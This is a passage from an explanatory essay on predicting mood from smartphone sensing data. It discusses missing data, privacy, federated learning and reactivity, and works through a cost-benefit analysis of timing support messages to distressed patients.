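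Missing data reduce the benefit further. Zhu and colleagues excluded 46 of their 179 participants because they had answered fewer than 40 of the 70 surveys, and more than half of the original group had no Bluetooth data. If the gaps were random, an estimate available on 70% of days would provide 70% of the benefit. But a depressed person may stop answering questions and let the phone run down, and the data would then be missing on the days when they matter most.

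Phone data are also hard to make anonymous. Xu, Zhang and colleagues released only daily summaries, to approved researchers, because raw locations can reveal who someone is. Yet in their own test, they used such summaries to match 46% of days to the right participant. LiKamWa and colleagues accept that their protections were not good enough for a public release. One alternative is federated learning, in which each phone trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only its changes to the model. But people's habits differ between countries, and *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) cites evidence that national or partly personalised models often beat a global one.

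Finally, being monitored may change how people behave. A woman who has to rate her mood every afternoon may notice that she is miserable and go to the gym to cheer herself up. The forecaster would then learn a relation between mood and exercise that disappears when the questions stop. MoodScope hid users' earlier ratings while they entered a new one, to limit a related effect.

### Timing support for a patient

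These drawbacks are easier to justify when the forecaster needs to know mood itself. Hammelrath and colleagues have in mind an app that detects when a patient's distress is high or rising and offers a short breathing exercise or suggests an activity. The forecast then no longer depends on the weak link from mood to behaviour. An estimate that has a correlation of 0.3 with mood adds 0.09 to the R² for mood, and the break-even point falls to about ten observations, provided the forecaster has already learned from other people's data how to combine the sensor readings.

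Suppose the app sends a message whenever estimated distress is in its highest tenth, and both estimated and actual distress follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.3, about 22% of the messages will reach the patient during the worst tenth of her moments, compared with 10% if the app sends them at random. If a message does 10 units of good at such a moment and 2 units of harm, by annoying her, at any other, random messages do a net 0.8 units of harm each on average, and phone-timed messages do a net 0.6 units of good. If the annoyance does 4 units of harm instead, phone-timed messages do a net harm of about 1.0 unit each.

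Asking the patient would be more accurate. With a correlation of 0.8, about 56% of the messages would arrive during the worst tenth of her moments, for an average gain of 3.9 each even with the higher penalty for annoyance. But she would have to answer questions all day, often when she needed no help. That may be reasonable to ask of someone in acute danger for a week or two. Someone who needs support over several years may stop answering, so a poor estimate that requires no effort from her could be more useful.

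The marginal result from the Berlin outpatients suggests that 0.3 is optimistic for patients at present. Even an accurate forecast would not guarantee that the messages help, since a patient may be least able to do a breathing exercise when she is most distressed. A clinic could test both the forecast and the messages by sending some messages at random times and others when the phone's estimate is high. It could then compare how patients feel an hour after a message with how they feel an hour after similar moments without one.
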